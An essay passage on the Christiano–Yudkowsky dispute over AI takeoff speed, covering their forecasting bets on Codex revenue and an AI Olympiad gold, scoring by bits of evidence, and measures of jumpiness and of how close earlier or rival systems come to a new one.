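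This is a serious objection to the trend-based test when someone chooses the metric after the event. Christiano's answer was to choose the metric beforehand. If several metrics look plausible today, someone who expects continuity should give each a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does. Christiano could name some, and the two could bet on them.

He sketched how the scoring might work. Suppose Yudkowsky gives 20% to something crazy happening on each of five questions and Christiano gives 5%. If nothing crazy happens on any of them,

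(0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4

so the results were 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's forecasts, which is a little over one bit of evidence. If exactly one crazy thing happens, the ratio is about 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Five questions can't settle much either way, but fifty could.

Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano would disagree often enough. He described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and said that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit when those years turned out as both expected. Christiano had said during the original conversation that anyone who wants to claim that events surprised their opponents has to "say something in advance".

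Yudkowsky made the same demand of Christiano. He wrote that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect wasn't enough, and he gave Amodei credit for predicting it beforehand. The two men disagreed about trends but agreed that a person earns credit through recorded forecasts. Some readers wanted a stricter standard. One objected to counting Yudkowsky's broad predictions as a track record because nobody had defined in advance what would make them right or wrong.

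### The bet on Codex

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to bet on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, when it was a few weeks old. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant had been useless. Christiano thought Codex was still useless, though he agreed that it was a radically better demonstration. He expected it to improve smoothly with each doubling in size, and its revenue to start at perhaps less than $10 million a year and then double every year.

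Yudkowsky had no competing forecast. Five years of stagnation wouldn't have surprised him, and neither would a massive leap within two years. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would go over or under some figure, because only big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential and he himself would win if it looked jumpier, but neither could say how to measure the difference, and they never made the bet. Both also thought income might not reflect a jump in ability, because programmers could be slow to adopt a better tool and competition could keep its price far below its value.

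Two months later, in the comments, Christiano proposed a measure for machine translation that would have served. He guessed that most of the growth in its value, counted in logarithms, would come in years when the value less than tripled:

jumpiness = log growth in years of more than threefold growth ÷ total log growth

If yearly income goes 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, its jumpiness is 0. If it goes 10, 10, 10, 160, 160, its jumpiness is 1, even though it starts and ends at the same values. Jumpiness is a trend-based measure that two opponents can agree on before they know the result.

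Christiano's curve for Codex reaches at most $160 million a year in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. Coding tools needed only about half a per cent of that to beat his figure, and they very probably did. Yudkowsky can't count this as a win, because he had declined to predict anything and, by his own account, would have been no more surprised by a slump.

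Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed betting against the market. Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies that profit from AI, because its lead in chips wouldn't last. He had lost a version of this bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no opinion on Nvidia, but said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano could therefore bet against the market when Yudkowsky wouldn't take the other side, though winning would be little evidence about takeoff.

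### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano made only one bet, which came out of the comments. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano first put this at about 1%, then gave less than 4% by the end of 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

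Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote down the terms. An AI built before the contest had to earn a gold medal at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the time limits for human contestants. He also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. After emailing Yudkowsky he treated the other forecast as exactly 16%, which gives a simple score:

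gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

If an observer started out trusting both men equally, a gold should make her trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One reader thought this was far too strong because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the calculation to a footnote.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. Christiano had posted his rules for conceding there. He would accept only fully correct answers, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He also noted that he and Yudkowsky might have been predicting slightly different events. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano would have given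 about a 10% chance to a version that let companies attempt the 2025 problems until then.

That difference turned out not to matter. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, with the sixth problem unsolved. A reader of Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Christiano's narrower prediction about the hardest problem appears to have held.

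Most reactions judged the result against what people had expected. One reader called it close to a win for Yudkowsky as soon as OpenAI announced it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) stresses that prediction markets had rated a gold unlikely. It quotes Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort and had been Steinhardt's doctoral student. In 2021, Wei predicted a score of only 30% on the MATH benchmark for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The post considers OpenAI's claim to have won with a general language model more important than the medal.

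The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious. He pointed out that a team of students could go from bronze to gold if they had several days per problem, or if their leader submitted only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on results whose conditions the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. This is the baseline problem again, since a forecast of "gold" is unclear unless the rules of the test are clear.

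### What one bet can settle

The bet shows that Yudkowsky's forecast was better. A gold carried about 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky won by one bit. With a threshold of 10%, the result was a discontinuity by Christiano's forecast but not by Yudkowsky's. Both men had thought a gold was improbable, though, and a reader of Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given it a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%.

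Christiano said when he wrote down the terms of the bet that whether a trend broke is a different matter. There was almost no trend to extend, and few people had worked on proving theorems with AI, so the bet didn't test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written just before the contest, described the baseline as already high because of Google's AlphaProof system. Google had scored 28 points the year before, so reaching 35 meant solving one more problem, although the method had changed.

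Part of Christiano's error also had little to do with AI. His estimate rose from about 1% to 8% in a week when no new system appeared, because he had misjudged how hard the contest problems were. He later called this a typical mistake about one's own field. But AI did move faster than he had forecast. He wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with suitable problems. The gold came from language models instead, and he must have given that route less than 8%.

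Yet Christiano had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would move his odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which means treating a gold as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff is coming as if it isn't. He reasoned that a gold would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling. So he was prepared to count a surprise as evidence about how AI progress works, even though he thought the same event was weak evidence about trends.

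### Earlier systems and rivals

So far, the two camps define jumps mostly by trends or mechanisms and give credit for forecasts. They may argue most heatedly about a third question, whether an earlier or rival system could have done nearly the same.

Christiano had no strong view on whether a precursor would contain 90% of the technology. His main claim was that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the world-ending system. If that system could foom in a day, some system years earlier could have foomed in a month, and would have done so first. His essay makes a similar argument about money. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would transform the world, and profited in the meantime.

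Yudkowsky's objection concerns the same gap. He thought it quite possible that one project would spend $1 billion on the right path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He also denied that AI technology from six months before the decisive system would get 95% of the way to a foom.

The criterion can be written as a ratio:

closeness = effect of the best earlier or rival system ÷ effect of the new system

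A ratio near 1 means that the new system changes little by itself, and a ratio near 0 means that its owner has something nobody else has. Calculating the ratio doesn't require a forecast, and it can be small even when a metric stays on trend. If the effect of the best system doubles every D months, the ratio for a system from six months earlier is 2^(−6 ÷ D), which is 71% with a doubling time of a year and 1.6% with a doubling time of a month.

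The two men also disagreed about which of these cases will apply. Christiano argued that AI will overtake human researchers when its abilities double about once a year, since they will be growing at roughly that speed when its contribution matches theirs. He asked why this should not happen until AI's abilities could double in ten seconds. If he is right, a six-month lead will be modest when AI overtakes human researchers. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a threshold that starts the fast phase before then, and he rejected the idea that one can measure "how fast the AI community makes progress".

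The disputed cases look different when one asks this third question.

| Case | Past trend | What people expected | Earlier or rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yudkowsky sees a clear break, Christiano a few years | Surprised gradualists, according to Yudkowsky; Christiano found it very unsurprising | No comparable team was working on Go |
| GPT-3 | One or two years ahead, on Barnett's curve | Shocked many who expected scaling to fail | GPT-2 lacked several of its abilities |
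| AlphaFold 2 | Neither man gave a series | Shocked the field, according to Yudkowsky | The first AlphaFold was not good enough to replace laboratory methods |
| Codex | Smooth with model size, according to Christiano | Surprisingly good, according to Yudkowsky | No useful rival on the market |
| Olympiad gold | Almost no trend to extend | 8% for Christiano, 16% for Yudkowsky | Two companies with equal scores; 28 points a year earlier |

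The Olympiad result surprised both men but gave neither company a lead over the other. Codex had no useful rival, but Christiano still saw no break because its value was small. For him, a gap between a system and its rivals matters only if the system's value is large in absolute terms.

### The case against this reading

Christiano could reply that surprise is evidence about takeoff as well as a way to score forecasts. In a related discussion, he describes a new technology as starting out worse than the old one and improving until it overtakes it. In a big field, people notice and invest well before that point, so observers have two continuous curves and "a lot of data before the crossover point". On this argument, continuity matters because it makes progress predictable, which gives people warning. Someone who keeps losing bets about near-term AI probably misunderstands the curves, and so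 has less reason to trust their own view of takeoff.

This is a good reason to connect the first two tests, but the connection is loose. Only people who look at the data and extend the curve get a warning, and forecasters have missed trends that continued. Christiano also grants that a private project can do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. The project then has its own data, while outsiders see only a sudden jump. He thought such cases were becoming rarer. A commenter added that even if progress over the next year is predictable, a new idea might still appear within ten years and overtake existing methods. Continuity would then give some warning, but perhaps not enough for rules or safety research that take a decade.

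Yudkowsky objects that this reading gives too much weight to precursors. He imagined an AI that doubles world output over four years before real AGI arrives, as Christiano's slow takeoff requires, and concluded that everyone would still die. In his view, the gap between systems affects who builds the fatal one and when, but not whether it kills people. His colleague Rob Bensinger made a related point at the start of a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Bensinger said it is a fact about the physical world whether an algorithm exists that could reason about science as well as people do without enormous computing power, and he didn't see how the usual small size of innovations bears on that.

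Surprise also has a different role for Yudkowsky, who thinks the future is hard to predict, so a result that people failed to foresee supports his view directly. Christiano accepted this when he said a gold medal would suggest, among other things, that his error bars were too narrow. But someone who says almost anything could happen can't lose much credit when something boring happens, and can't gain much either, as with Codex.

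The reading therefore fits Christiano better than Yudkowsky. Christiano's main claim is about earlier systems, while Yudkowsky cares about a threshold and argues about earlier systems because Christiano relies on them.

More recent arguments have shifted towards trends. In 2025, people judged the Olympiad bet by the odds given beforehand, but the 2026 argument that AI has begun to speed up its own development relies on rates of improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's index is rising faster than before didn't depend on anyone's forecast. The gap between companies looks less dramatic. Based on how far each model is ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is only about four months behind Claude Mythos Preview, though whether that is a narrow gap depends on how fast AI is improving.
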